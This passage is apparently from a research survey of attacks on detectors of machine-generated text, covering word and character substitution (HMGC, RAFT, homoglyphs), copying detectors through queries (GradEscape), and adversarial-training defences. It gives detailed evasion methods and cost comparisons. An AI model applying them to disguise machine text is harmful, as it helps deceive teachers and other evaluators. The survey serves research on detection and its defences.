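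*On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) argues that the field has no consistent definition of such text. One definition it quotes, by Crothers and colleagues, covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a human essay once a program has corrected its grammar. Another, by Wu and colleagues, requires the text to be cohesive and grammatically sound. Taken literally, it would exclude machine text that an attacker had filled with errors.

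Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, showed how much such choices can matter. They noticed that studies of paraphrasing attacks assume a text keeps its author when a model rewrites it. Other studies use human texts rewritten by a model as examples of machine text, which assumes that the author changes. Tripto and colleagues scored the same detectors under both assumptions on texts paraphrased by ChatGPT. On answers from a Reddit forum, a trained detector scored 0.51 if the author stayed the same and 0.88 if the paraphraser became the author. On news articles, it scored 0.83 under the first assumption and 0.60 under the second.

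They conclude that heavy paraphrasing should change a text's author when style is what matters, as in detection, and they doubt its value as an attack on detectors. Their objection is sound if the task is to identify which model wrote a text. It is weaker against an ordinary evasion attack, because when DIPPER rewrites a text by ChatGPT, the author is still a machine, whether that is DIPPER or ChatGPT.

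Uncertain labels led researchers to leave out some tests. Macko and colleagues applied their attacks to both human and machine texts, but excluded the altered human texts from their experiments because they weren't sure those texts still counted as human-written.

Other papers have tried to replace the simple division between human and machine text. *LLM-DetectAIve* (2024) introduces a detector with four classes: human text, machine text, machine text that a machine has humanized, and human text that a machine has polished. It has no class for machine text that a person has revised. *Beemo* (2024) covers that case with 2,187 machine texts edited by people with experience in professional writing, editing and translation. It also includes versions edited by language models.

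### The same attack under different names

Some of the apparent gap comes from how researchers classified the work. The survey, for example, lists paraphrasing, prompting and adversarial attacks under separate headings.

Other researchers used the label "authorship obfuscation". This field is older than ChatGPT and began as a way to hide a person's writing style from software that identifies authors. It had its own shared task by 2018. *A Girl Has A Name* (2020) reports that programs built to disguise a writer's style left traces, which a classifier built on BERT and GPT-2 could recognise with an average F1 of 0.87. Such a classifier is already close to a detector of machine text, because it recognises text that software has altered.

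Macko and colleagues combined the two subjects when they ran ten obfuscation methods against 37 detectors in 11 languages. They treat adversarial attacks as a subset of obfuscation, and their ten methods include DFTFooler and look-alike letters, which other researchers would call adversarial attacks. *AuthorMist* separates the subjects, noting that most earlier work on evasion hid an individual's style, while it aims to hide a machine's.

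DIPPER makes the confusion easy to see, because five works from within eight months of each other classify the same paraphraser in four ways:

| Work | Date | How it classifies a DIPPER rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | October 2023 | Paraphrasing attack, separate from adversarial attacks |
| Macko and colleagues | January 2024 | Authorship obfuscation |
| *Stumbling Blocks* | February 2024 | Non-adversarial attack |
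| Zhou and colleagues | April 2024 | Adversarial attack |
| Dugan and colleagues | May 2024 | Adversarial attack |

Dugan and colleagues use the broadest definition, and even count British spelling as an adversarial attack.

Pu and colleagues ran TextFooler, a standard adversarial attack, against six detectors in 2022. *Stumbling Blocks* instead credits Shi and colleagues with the first adversarial attack on detectors, in 2023.

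This explanation is an inference from published classifications, but readers can check it by comparing the papers. It explains why a careful survey could report so little work, but not why the total was still modest under the broadest definition.

### No shared benchmark

Researchers who attacked sentiment classifiers had shared datasets, and from 2020 they could also use the TextAttack library. Those who studied detectors, as Dugan and colleagues complain, mostly generated their own test texts, which made their claims hard to verify or compare.

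Dugan and colleagues compared their dataset, RAID, with twelve earlier ones, only two of which included attacks. One of those two consists of computer code, and the other, MGTBench, has just 2,817 texts. Two public competitions in detecting machine-generated text, one of them Russian, were held by 2023, but their datasets contained no attacked texts. RAID has 6.2 million texts and applies eleven attacks across eight kinds of writing.

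So MGTBench is a small exception to the claim that no shared benchmark covered attacks before 2024. It is less clear whether the lack of a benchmark discouraged anyone. Dugan and colleagues blame it for inflated claims about accuracy, not for a shortage of attacks. All fifteen works counted above appeared without RAID, and researchers could easily make their own test sets, since a language model can produce thousands of texts on request. RAID itself consists largely of attacks that had already been published, including DIPPER. Because a benchmark of attacks needs attacks to collect, its late arrival may be as much a result of the shortage as a cause.

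A benchmark makes later work easier. Shill and Nandi built their 2026 study on two public datasets, RAID and DetectRL. Evading detectors has also become a subject for competitions. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes one team's attempt to train a model to do this. However, Geng and Poibeau still saw no universal benchmark in October 2025, and they suspect that the variety of uses and the constant release of new models may always prevent one.

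### Unpublished work by humanizer companies

Companies that sell humanizers have an obvious incentive to study how detectors fail and to keep what they learn private. If they were doing this work in 2023, published research would understate how much people knew about attacking detectors.

The evidence is indirect. Macko and colleagues tested two free tools from GitHub, GPTZzzs and GPTZeroBypasser, and avoided paid services. One tool swaps words for dictionary synonyms, and the other uses look-alike letters and invisible characters. Hobbyists were therefore building evasion tools by January 2024, but with techniques much like those researchers had already published.

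Commercial humanizers can be effective against at least some detectors. Shill and Nandi cite a test by Shportko and Verbitsky (2025) in which a commercial humanizer lowered the F1 of Binoculars from 0.750 to 0.553. The test doesn't show how the company developed its product, or whether anyone had done similar work before the survey.

### Ranking the explanations

The ranking below gives more weight to evidence that covers many works, so a researcher's stated reason doesn't automatically outrank an inference. For example, Pu and colleagues say that queries are impractical, which explains their own choice of attack, but others may have avoided the subject for different reasons.

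| Rank | Explanation | Basis | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers classified similar work under other names | Inferred from the papers' own categories | Why the survey found so little |
| 2 | The target was new | Inferred from publication dates | Why most early attacks date from 2023 |
| 3 | Queries were expensive | Stated by Pu and colleagues and by Meng and colleagues | Why few people attacked commercial detectors |
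| 4 | Cheap attacks were enough | Stated by Pu and colleagues | Why likelihood detectors drew few optimised attacks |
| 5 | Rewriting doesn't change the label | Inferred from the task | Why attackers preferred paraphrasing to small edits |
| 6 | There was no large shared benchmark | Inferred from Dugan and colleagues' comparison of datasets | Why results were hard to compare |
| 7 | Companies did the work in private | Conjecture | Possibly some missing publications |

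The order of the explanations in the middle of the table is debatable. The explanation that queries were expensive ranks above the one that low-effort attacks were enough because query prices are known and were an obstacle for every commercial detector, while results on trained detectors directly contradict the second explanation. The argument from the label is logically stronger than either, but nobody seems to have given it as a reason for choosing one attack over another.

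## 2024: word and character substitution tested on detectors

Adversarial examples were the first kind of attack that Yang and colleagues wanted explored. In 2024, several groups tried them on ChatGPT-era detectors, replacing either words or characters.

### Choosing which words to replace

Zhou and colleagues, who still thought research of this kind limited, published an attack called HMGC. Like TextFooler, it ranks the words of a text by importance and replaces them one at a time, but it ranks them by two measures at once:

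$$I_i = (1-\alpha)\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_1 + \alpha\left[\text{ppl}(t_{\setminus i}) - \text{ppl}(t)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the detector's loss, $e_i$ is the vector that represents word i, ppl is the text's perplexity under a language model, and $t_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word i. The first term is large if a small change to the word would affect the detector a lot. The second is large if the text becomes less predictable without the word. Zhou and colleagues set α to 0.2, so the first term counts for more. The attack then works as follows:

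1. Hide the most important word and let a model like BERT propose words for the gap.
2. Insert the proposal that lowers the detector's score most, then go on to the next word.
3. Reject replacements that are a different part of speech or that change the meaning of the surrounding passage too much, according to an automatic similarity score.
4. Rank the words again and repeat until the detector labels the text human or the attack reaches its limit, which is 40% of the words.

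A word can fit the gap without being a synonym of the word it replaces. "Hate" fits almost anywhere that "like" does, so the attack relies heavily on the similarity score to preserve the meaning.

The gradient in the first term requires white-box access. Zhou and colleagues had this access to a RoBERTa detector trained on HC3, a public collection of human and ChatGPT answers. They treated a second detector, CheckGPT, as a black box that returns only labels. They ran it on 720,000 texts, trained a surrogate on its labels and attacked the surrogate instead. An attacker would need a great many queries to do this to a commercial service.

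The table shows how much each attack reduced the share of machine texts that the detectors caught, in percent. The texts averaged about 140 words.

| Attack | HC3 detector (white-box) | CheckGPT (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary synonyms | 2.6 | 16.8 |
| Words proposed by BERT | 3.7 | 24.2 |
| DIPPER | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| HMGC | 97.3 | 46.4 |

The HC3 detector withstood every attack that did not use its parameters, but misclassified almost all the texts that HMGC had tailored to it. Removing the perplexity term reduced HMGC's effect on CheckGPT, the black-box target, from 46.4% to 38.3%, but barely changed its effect on the HC3 detector. This is probably because many detectors respond to predictable wording, whereas a gradient is specific to one model.

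*RAFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the target detector's scores but not its parameters, and changes at most 10% of the words. It also ranks the words first, using a helper model instead of the target. If the helper is an ordinary language model, RAFT picks the words with the highest probability under that model, much as DFTFooler did. If the helper is OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, RAFT picks the words that most affect that detector's score. GPT-3.5 then generates replacements that fit the context. RAFT considers only those with the right part of speech and keeps the one that lowers the target's score most.

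The table gives AUROC on news articles written by GPT-3.5, with RAFT using a language model as its helper. Ghostbuster is a classifier that uses word probabilities from several weaker language models. Raidar has a language model rewrite the text and measures how much the text changes.

| Detector | No attack | DIPPER | Shi and colleagues' word replacement | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
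| Log-rank | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| DetectGPT | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Raidar | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With OpenAI's GPT-2 detector as helper instead, RAFT lowered Raidar's AUROC to 0.60.

The AUROCs near 0 show that the attack overshot, like Wolff and Wolff's homoglyphs, producing text less predictable than ordinary human writing.

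RAFT hardly needed the target's scores. Without consulting Fast-DetectGPT, Wang and colleagues lowered its AUROC only to 0.75 by replacing random words, but to 0.003 when they used the helper to choose the words. Texts tuned against the log-rank detector fooled Fast-DetectGPT too, with an AUROC of 0.002. Likelihood detectors all measure predictability in some form, so an attacker who makes a text less predictable can fool several of them without querying any.

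The quality of RAFT's text is more doubtful. In one news report, a crash that "claimed the lives of two young children" became one that "claimed the deaths of two young minors". Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare altered texts with human-written ones. Of 396 responses, 185 preferred the human text, 182 expressed no preference and 29 rejected both texts as poor. Wang and colleagues took the near tie between the first two groups as evidence that the texts were indistinguishable. But readers who couldn't tell the texts apart should sometimes have preferred the altered one, and the reported breakdown includes no such responses.

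### Replacing characters

Creo and Pudasaini (2024), in *SilverSpeak*, tested homoglyphs on seven detectors, using five datasets of 2,000 texts each. They replaced 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the characters at random, or every character that had a look-alike. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares a detector's labels with the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

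TP and TN count the machine and human texts the detector labels correctly, FP counts human texts it flags, and FN counts machine texts it misses. A perfect detector scores 1, and one whose labels are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.17 when 5% of the characters were replaced, and to −0.01 when all replaceable characters were.

The table shows the results on student essays. ArguGPT is a RoBERTa detector trained on argumentative essays.

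| Detector | Original | 5% replaced | 10% | 20% | Usual label after heavy replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguGPT | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Human |
| Binoculars | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 | Human |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.00 | Human |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Human |
| Ghostbuster | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.00 | Machine |
| DetectGPT | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 | Machine |

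The last column matters because Creo and Pudasaini altered the human texts as well as the machine ones. A coefficient of 0 can mean that a detector flags nothing or that it flags everything. Heavy replacement made Ghostbuster and DetectGPT flag nearly everything, so a student trying to evade them would have been caught. The paper calls all of these results evasion, which overstates what the attack achieved.

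Homoglyphs affect the detectors in different ways. They lower the probabilities that likelihood detectors measure, because a tokenizer splits an altered word into more and rarer pieces. When Creo and Pudasaini plotted ArguGPT's internal representations, the original human and machine texts formed two separate clusters. The altered texts formed a third cluster that mixed both kinds, so the final layer had little basis for separating them. Homoglyph attacks are among the easiest to undo, because software can convert the look-alike letters back before the detector runs.

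### Which changes do the most damage

*Stumbling Blocks* compares four families of attack, all carried out without access to the detector. Editing changes characters in a finished text. Paraphrasing rewords the text, from swapping in single synonyms to rewriting whole passages. Prompting changes the request given to the model. Co-generation alters the text while the model is writing it, for example by inserting an emoji after each sentence and deleting all the emojis once the text is finished. The model's word choices depended on the emojis, so the words are less probable without them.

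The table shows the percentage of its original AUROC that each kind of detector kept, averaged over attacks of different strengths.

| Detectors | Editing | Paraphrasing | Prompting | Co-generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 51.8 | 61.9 | 91.3 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| Trained | 76.7 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 92.2 | 89.6 |
| Watermark test | 99.9 | 97.2 | – | 100.0 | 99.0 |

The paper's headline figure is an average loss of 35%. A simple average over the rows of its leaderboard gives about 26%, so the figure depends on how one weights the detectors and attacks. The difference between likelihood and trained detectors is clear with either average, even though the likelihood detectors had the advantage of scoring text with the model that generated it. Changing two to six characters in a text of about 120 tokens pushed most detectors below chance.

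Replacing words hurt detectors more than paraphrasing sentences did at the same measured similarity to the original. The paper attributes this to a few very improbable words sharply lowering a likelihood score, while a paraphraser spreads smaller changes over the text and adds machine patterns of its own. This is a good reason to study word substitution separately, a need that the popularity of paraphrasing had obscured.

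Trained detectors had a different weakness, sensitivity to the prompt. Just rewording the request to GPT-4 cut the AUROC of SimpleAI, a RoBERTa detector trained on HC3, by two-thirds, but made most of the other detectors more accurate. SimpleAI had learned from answers to one style of question, and the new requests probably produced text unlike its training data.

The watermark results seem to contradict *SilverSpeak*, where replacing 5% of the characters reduced a watermark test's coefficient to only 0.18. The amount of editing probably explains the difference. In the watermark that both studies used, each token determines which tokens are green in the next position, so changing one token can affect whether both it and the next token count as green. If a share f of the tokens changes at random, only about (1 − f)² of the tokens keep their bias towards green.

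The 200-token text in the earlier example had 40 more green tokens than chance would give and a z-score of 5.7. If 10% of its tokens change, about 32 of the 40 extra tokens remain and the z-score is 4.6, which is still strong evidence. If 70% change, fewer than 4 remain and the z-score is about 0.5. *Stumbling Blocks* altered only a few characters per text. In an example that Creo and Pudasaini give, replacing 10% of the characters changed the tokenization 70% of the time.

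*Stumbling Blocks* also tests a simple fix for DetectGPT that ignores the least probable tokens. Under a typing-error attack, this fix raised the AUROC of one version from 0.27 to 0.60, still below the 0.85 measured before the attack.

### What the benchmarks made comparable

These studies used different texts, detectors and measures, so their success rates can't be compared directly. RAID, a benchmark Dugan and colleagues released in May 2024, applies the same attacks to text from 11 generators under four sampling settings. The attacks include homoglyphs, invisible characters, extra spaces, deleted articles, misspellings, synonyms and paraphrasing. Dugan and colleagues had planned to use DFTFooler for the synonym attack, but instead wrote a method that doesn't rely on any of the large models that generated the texts.

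A shared dataset also let researchers test how detectors perform when their builders know the attacks in advance. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports on a competition in which teams built detectors for RAID and could see the code behind the attacks. Extra spaces and deleted articles, which had fooled unprepared detectors, became easy to handle. Homoglyphs remained the hardest attack, with a score of 49.2%, followed by paraphrasing at 60.6% and synonyms at 61.3%.

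Homoglyphs were hard only for teams that didn't clean up the text first. Cleaning can't undo synonym substitution or paraphrasing, because the new words are ordinary words. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector that cleans its input, and rates the effect of that cleaning on synonym substitution as "limited". It also notes that RAID's generators and attacks date from 2024, so a good score on RAID may not carry over to newer ones.

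DetectRL, another benchmark from 2024, is useful for checking results from RAID. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, trained the same detectors on small samples from both. With 64 training examples, a RoBERTa detector was 99.4% accurate on DetectRL's unattacked texts and 69.1% accurate on RAID's. Binoculars, which needs little training, scored 88.5% on DetectRL and 83.4% on RAID. A trained detector's accuracy can therefore depend heavily on which benchmark is used.

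### Retraining against an attacker who adapts

Adversarial training had almost stopped DFTFooler, but DFTFooler uses no information from the detector, so it couldn't adapt to the retraining. Zhou and colleagues tested a harder case for the defense, in which the attack could adapt. They attacked their surrogate of CheckGPT with HMGC, trained the surrogate further on the results, and repeated this for ten rounds.

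| Round | AUROC | Attacked machine texts caught | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.4% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.7% | 15 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 4.8% | 21 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 58.9% | 30 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 87.1% | 33 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 85.1% | 32 |

The detector began to recover only after three rounds of attack. It stopped improving after about seven rounds and 50,000 altered texts. At that point, roughly one attack in ten still succeeded, and each attack took more than three times as long as at the start.

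The retraining may also have made the detector flag more human texts as machine-written. Zhou and colleagues appear to have calculated AUROC from the detector's labels rather than its scores. If so, each figure is the average of two percentages, the share of human texts labelled correctly and the share of machine texts labelled correctly. On that reading, the share of human texts wrongly flagged rose from about 2% in the first round to about 11% in the tenth. That error rate would be too high for a university to use the detector, even if it resisted HMGC well.

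Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, trained the attacker and the detector together. Their system, GREATER, updates both at every training step, so the detector meets easy attacks first and harder ones later. The attacker works in four stages:

1. A small network, trained with the help of a surrogate detector, estimates how important each token is.
2. The attacker shifts the vectors of the important tokens in the direction that most changes the surrogate's output, and finds real words near the shifted vectors.
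3. It inserts these words one at a time, most important first, and asks the target for a label after each until the label changes to human.
4. It restores the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration that doesn't bring back the machine label.

This attack succeeded on 96.6% of texts against a detector built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, with an average of 63 queries. TextFooler succeeded on 72.3% with an average of 691 queries. The fourth stage roughly doubled the number of queries but reduced the share of changed tokens from 11.3% to 7.3%. Choosing the tokens at random still succeeded 75.8% of the time, so the detector was already fragile.

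The attack was less effective on other kinds of detector. It succeeded on 61.1% of texts against Fast-DetectGPT, 65.8% against Binoculars and 74.3% against a fine-tuned GPT-2 detector, compared with 17.4%, 31.4% and 35.1% for HMGC. The average of 63 queries doesn't apply to these three tests, in which the competing attacks used no queries. In a separate test on GPTZero, the attack succeeded every time, with an average of 43 queries per text. GPTZero's near-perfect results on unaltered text are therefore weak evidence of how it performs against someone who can query it repeatedly.

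The next table covers defenses and gives attack success rates in percent. Two of the comparison detectors were each trained on a fixed set of altered texts, one with character edits and the other with paraphrases.

| Attack | Ordinary detector | Trained on edits | Trained on paraphrases | GREATER's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 34.7 | 4.6 | 32.3 | 8.9 |
| DIPPER | 70.6 | 54.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
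| HMGC | 30.0 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 2.3 |
| TextFooler | 72.3 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 6.1 |
| GREATER's attacker | 96.6 | 87.1 | 84.3 | 46.1 |
| Average of all attacks tested | 45.2 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 5.5 |

Training a detector on one kind of change gave little protection against the others, as Pu and colleagues had feared. Training it jointly with an attacker, so that both kept updating, protected much more broadly, including against paraphrasing, which GREATER's attacker doesn't use. The joint updates were essential to this protection, since paraphrasing still succeeded 34.1% of the time against a detector trained on a fixed set of altered texts, ten times as often as with joint training.

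The attacker that the detector had trained with still succeeded on almost half the texts, but it needed three times as many queries, 191 on average. Success rates count only machine texts, so a detector can lower them by flagging more texts of every kind, including human ones. Judging any hardened detector fairly therefore also requires its false positive rate.

In 2026, Duan and colleagues trained GREATER's detector and RADAR, an earlier detector hardened against a paraphraser, on only 64 examples from RAID. Both fell close to chance when a language model rewrote the machine texts to sound more human. But RADAR had been only about 70% accurate on unattacked texts, and Li and colleagues had trained GREATER on 8,000 examples, so the result mainly applies to defenders with very little data.

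Their own system, REACT, also trains an attacker and a detector together, but its attacker rewrites whole passages. For each rewrite, it gives a language model the most human-looking text found so far to imitate and the most machine-looking text to avoid. Across four datasets, four attacks and training sets of 32 to 256 examples, attacks on REACT succeeded 10.0% of the time on average, 3.7 percentage points less than attacks on the best competing detector in each setting.

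## 2025: copying a detector through its answers

Model inversion, the second kind of attack that Yang and colleagues wanted explored, covers three separate goals. Extraction produces a copy that gives the same answers as the original. Architecture inference identifies the kind of model behind the detector, such as BERT or RoBERTa. Training-data recovery finds the texts the detector was trained on. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems, also treats copying a model's function and stealing its design as separate attacks.

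A copy is especially useful for evasion, because an attacker can query it for free and compute its gradients. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, describes copying a model, known as extraction, as a step towards evasion. Researchers had already copied other text models through their answers. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) describes how an attacker can fine-tune BERT on the answers of a service built on BERT. The method worked even when the queries were random strings of words.

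In 2024, Zhou and colleagues copied a detector using its answers on 720,000 texts. In 2025, Meng and colleagues needed answers on only 2,000 texts for their attack, GradEscape, which also tries to infer the detector's architecture. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to recover a detector's training data.

### Passing gradients through text

GradEscape trains an evader, a model that rewrites machine text so that a detector labels it human. The evader is usually a fine-tuned version of BART, a public model with 139 million parameters. Training requires machine texts (9,000 in the main tests) but no human ones.

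An evader can't be trained by simply following the gradient of the detector's score towards "human", because the gradient can't pass back through the text that the evader gives the detector. At each position, the evader assigns a probability to every possible token and then picks one. Suppose "help" has a probability of 0.70 and "aid" 0.30. If a small adjustment to the evader raises "aid" to 0.31, the evader still picks "help", so neither the text nor the detector's score changes. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, and here that effect is almost always zero.

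Meng and colleagues get around this by skipping the choice of token during training. A detector normally begins by looking up a vector for each token. GradEscape instead gives it an average of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

$$e_i = \sum_{v} P_i(v)\, w_v$$

Here $P_i(v)$ is the probability of token v at position i, and $w_v$ is that token's vector. In the example, the detector receives 70% of the vector for "help" plus 30% of the vector for "aid". Raising the probability of "aid" to 0.31 now changes this average slightly, and therefore the detector's score, so the gradient can reach the evader. These blends are used only during training, and the finished evader writes real words.

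The evader has to fool the detector and stay close to the original text, so training minimises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wording}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{meaning}}$$

The detector term is large when the detector doesn't label the text "human". The wording term is large when the evader assigns low probabilities to the original tokens. The meaning term measures the distance between vectors that a separate model computes for the original and the rewrite. It is included because changing "yes" to "no" adds little to the wording term but reverses the meaning. Raising α and β makes the rewrites more faithful, but fewer of them get past the detector.

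The weighted average also requires the evader and the detector to split text into the same tokens. BART and RoBERTa do, but BERT splits text differently. The researchers knew of no ready-made rewriting model that matched it, so they built one from BERT and first trained it to repeat its input.

### Results with full access

Meng and colleagues used four datasets: news articles by Grover, ChatGPT's answers to questions, ChatGPT's research abstracts, and Wikipedia introductions by a version of GPT-3. The table shows the percentage of machine texts that evaded MPU, a trained detector designed to handle short texts. The researchers adjusted the attacks so that each kept about the same share of the original wording.

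| Texts | GradEscape | DFTFooler | DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96.6 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Answers | 76.6 | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Abstracts | 40.4 | 17.3 | 0.5 |
| Wikipedia | 61.6 | 59.9 | 0.8 |

GradEscape did at least as well as DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model, on every dataset. But the comparison puts DIPPER at a disadvantage, because DIPPER can also rewrite text much more heavily, keeping less of the wording.

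GradEscape lost key information more often than the paraphraser DIPPER on three of the four datasets, although the researchers had criticised paraphrasers for this flaw. The researchers had GPT-4o compare 300 originals per dataset with their rewrites and judge whether the changes lost key information. It flagged major changes in 29% of GradEscape's answers, 33% of its abstracts and 21% of its Wikipedia texts, against 11% to 12% for DIPPER. GradEscape did better only on news, at 7% against 14%. In one example, ChatGPT had written that cracking your knuckles was unlikely to damage your joints, and the rewrite stated that "damage to your joints is possible".

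### Was GradEscape the first gradient-based attack?

Zhou and colleagues used a detector's gradients in the white-box version of HMGC, published in April 2024, and Ji and colleagues used them in their attack on Grover. Both attacks came before GradEscape, which Meng and colleagues call the first gradient-based evader for attacking detectors, so their claim is wrong if taken literally. They do not cite HMGC.

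The narrower claim that GradEscape was the first to train a rewriting model with a detector's gradients is more plausible. HMGC uses gradients to edit one text and has to start again for the next, whereas GradEscape's trained model can rewrite any number of texts without further access to the detector. In 2023, *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* described training a model to evade a detector, but that method learned from the detector's scores, not its gradients.

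### Inferring the architecture

When the attacker can only query the detector, GradEscape first makes a copy of the detector and then trains the evader against that copy. The copy is easier to train if it starts from the same public model as the detector.

A detector's scores can reveal which pre-trained model it uses. Each pre-trained model comes with its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and tokenizers differ in how they treat details such as extra spaces. The attacker submits a text twice, the second time with an edit that only some tokenizers ignore. If the score stays exactly the same, the detector probably uses one of those tokenizers. If the score changes, the attacker can rule them out. A few such comparisons can narrow down the candidates.

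Meng and colleagues tried this on two commercial detectors. Sapling's scores were consistent with only one of three candidates, RoBERTa, though they note that this doesn't prove Sapling uses it. Scribbr's scores matched none of the three. The researchers still used RoBERTa to copy Scribbr, and the attack on Scribbr succeeded more often than the one on Sapling. An attacker can therefore succeed without knowing the detector's architecture.

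### Copying the verdicts

Meng and colleagues made the copy by submitting a mixture of human and machine texts to the detector, recording only its labels, and fine-tuning a public model on them. In their laboratory tests, 2,000 queries, one-sixth of the number of texts used to train the detectors, gave evasion rates about 90% as high as full access did.

The results behind the 90% figure differed widely between detectors. With 4,000 queries, only 36.6% of the ChatGPT answers evaded MPU, less than half the rate with full access. With the same number of queries, every text in all four datasets evaded CheckGPT, compared with only 53% to 97% with full access. The researchers think CheckGPT's simple design, in which only the last part of the network is trained, kept the copy from overfitting.

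Copying also worked on a version of GLTR, although GLTR isn't a fine-tuned language model. With 2,000 queries, evasion rates rose from 3–26% to 53–72%.

In these tests, the queries came from the same datasets as the detectors' training texts, which probably made the detectors easier to copy. An attacker who has enough labelled texts of this kind may not need queries. When the researchers trained a stand-in detector on 12,000 such texts, without querying the target, the evader did nearly as well as it had with full access in their main tests.

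In *MASH*, Gu, Li and Hu (2026) retested GradEscape and found it less reliable. It succeeded on 0% to 52% of texts against a RoBERTa detector, depending on the dataset, and on 37% to 95% against Binoculars. They were presenting a rival attack, so they had little incentive to make GradEscape perform well. Still, the variation suggests that its success depends heavily on the texts and settings.

### Two commercial detectors

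Meng and colleagues attacked each commercial detector on the two datasets where it had done comparatively well. Before the attack, at most 2.6% of the machine texts passed as human. The table shows the percentage that passed afterwards, next to the best result from four attacks that use no queries.

| Detector and texts | GradEscape | Best attack without queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sapling, answers | 44.8 | 39.7 (DIPPER) |
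| Sapling, Wikipedia | 57.8 | 46.2 (DFTFooler) |
| Scribbr, answers | 78.5 | 66.9 (random synonyms) |
| Scribbr, abstracts | 65.8 | 56.4 (sentence paraphraser) |

GradEscape's average is 61.7%. The queries cost about $10 per dataset on Sapling and nothing on Scribbr.

In each row, GradEscape beat the best attack without queries by only 5 to 12 percentage points. But the best attack without queries was different in each row, and an attacker who can't query the detector wouldn't know which to choose. Using DIPPER every time would have averaged 43.6%.

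Neither detector was as accurate as the best ones of 2026. Sapling classified only 78% of the Wikipedia texts correctly before the attack, and Scribbr has since introduced a stronger model. The results therefore don't show that 2,000 queries would be enough to copy a detector such as Pangram.

### When copying pays for itself

TextFooler needs 500 to 700 queries for every text it attacks, while GradEscape needs 2,000 once. The copy therefore pays for itself after three or four texts (2,000 divided by 700 is 2.9, and 2,000 divided by 500 is 4). At Sapling's price for short texts, the queries would cost:

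| Texts to disguise | TextFooler | GradEscape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50–3.50 | $10 |
| 4 | $10–14 | $10 |
| 100 | $250–350 | $10 |
| 1,000 | $2,500–3,500 | $10 |

A higher price per query raises both costs by the same proportion, so the break-even point stays the same. It comes sooner if TextFooler needs more queries per text. Gu and colleagues measured an average of 2,914, at which the copy would pay for itself with the first text. At Pangram's standard price, 2,000 queries on 750-word documents would cost about $750, which is still little for a company with many customers.

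TextFooler, however, checks its edits against the real detector, so the attacker knows whether a text has passed. GradEscape's user has to query the detector once more per text to find out, which would add about $5 for a thousand short texts. The attacker also needs a graphics card to train GradEscape's evader, though training took Meng and colleagues less than 50 minutes. If the company updates its detector, the copy may go out of date.

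A student with one essay has little reason to copy a detector, but someone selling rewrites could use the same copy for every customer. Copying may also be harder for the detector's owner to notice, because it uses 2,000 different texts that could pass for normal use, while TextFooler submits hundreds of nearly identical versions of one text.

### Hiding scores and protecting training data

A company could make the tokenizer much harder to identify by having its detector return only a label instead of a precise score, because the small changes involved would rarely flip a label. This would not stop the copying, since Meng and colleagues trained their copies on labels alone. Limiting queries would address the copying more directly, but 2,000 queries is few for a service that checks essays for whole universities. It is unclear whether anyone has tested how well such limits protect a detector.

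*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that, for text models, a defence against copying may not protect the training data, and vice versa.

The closest work on training data concerns other text classifiers. *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022) examines whether an attacker can extract private training data from a classifier. *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond* (2021) tests only whether particular data were used in training. Its attack on word vectors succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the leak carried over to a spam filter that returned only "spam" or "not spam". A similar attack seems possible on a detector that returns only "human" or "machine".

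Such an attack could also help people who evaluate detectors. Yang and colleagues worried that companies that don't disclose their training data might have trained their detectors on the public benchmarks others use to test them. A reliable membership test could show whether they had.

In *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) proved that, in theory, the same measure is best both for detecting a language model's output and for telling whether a text was in that model's training data. Despite the paper's title, their result doesn't reveal which texts a detector learned from.

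### Paraphrasing before scoring

Meng and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on keeping the detector secret. Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters in the version used here, paraphrases every text before it reaches the detector, both in training and in use. This should erase an attacker's small edits and make the detector rely on differences that survive paraphrasing.

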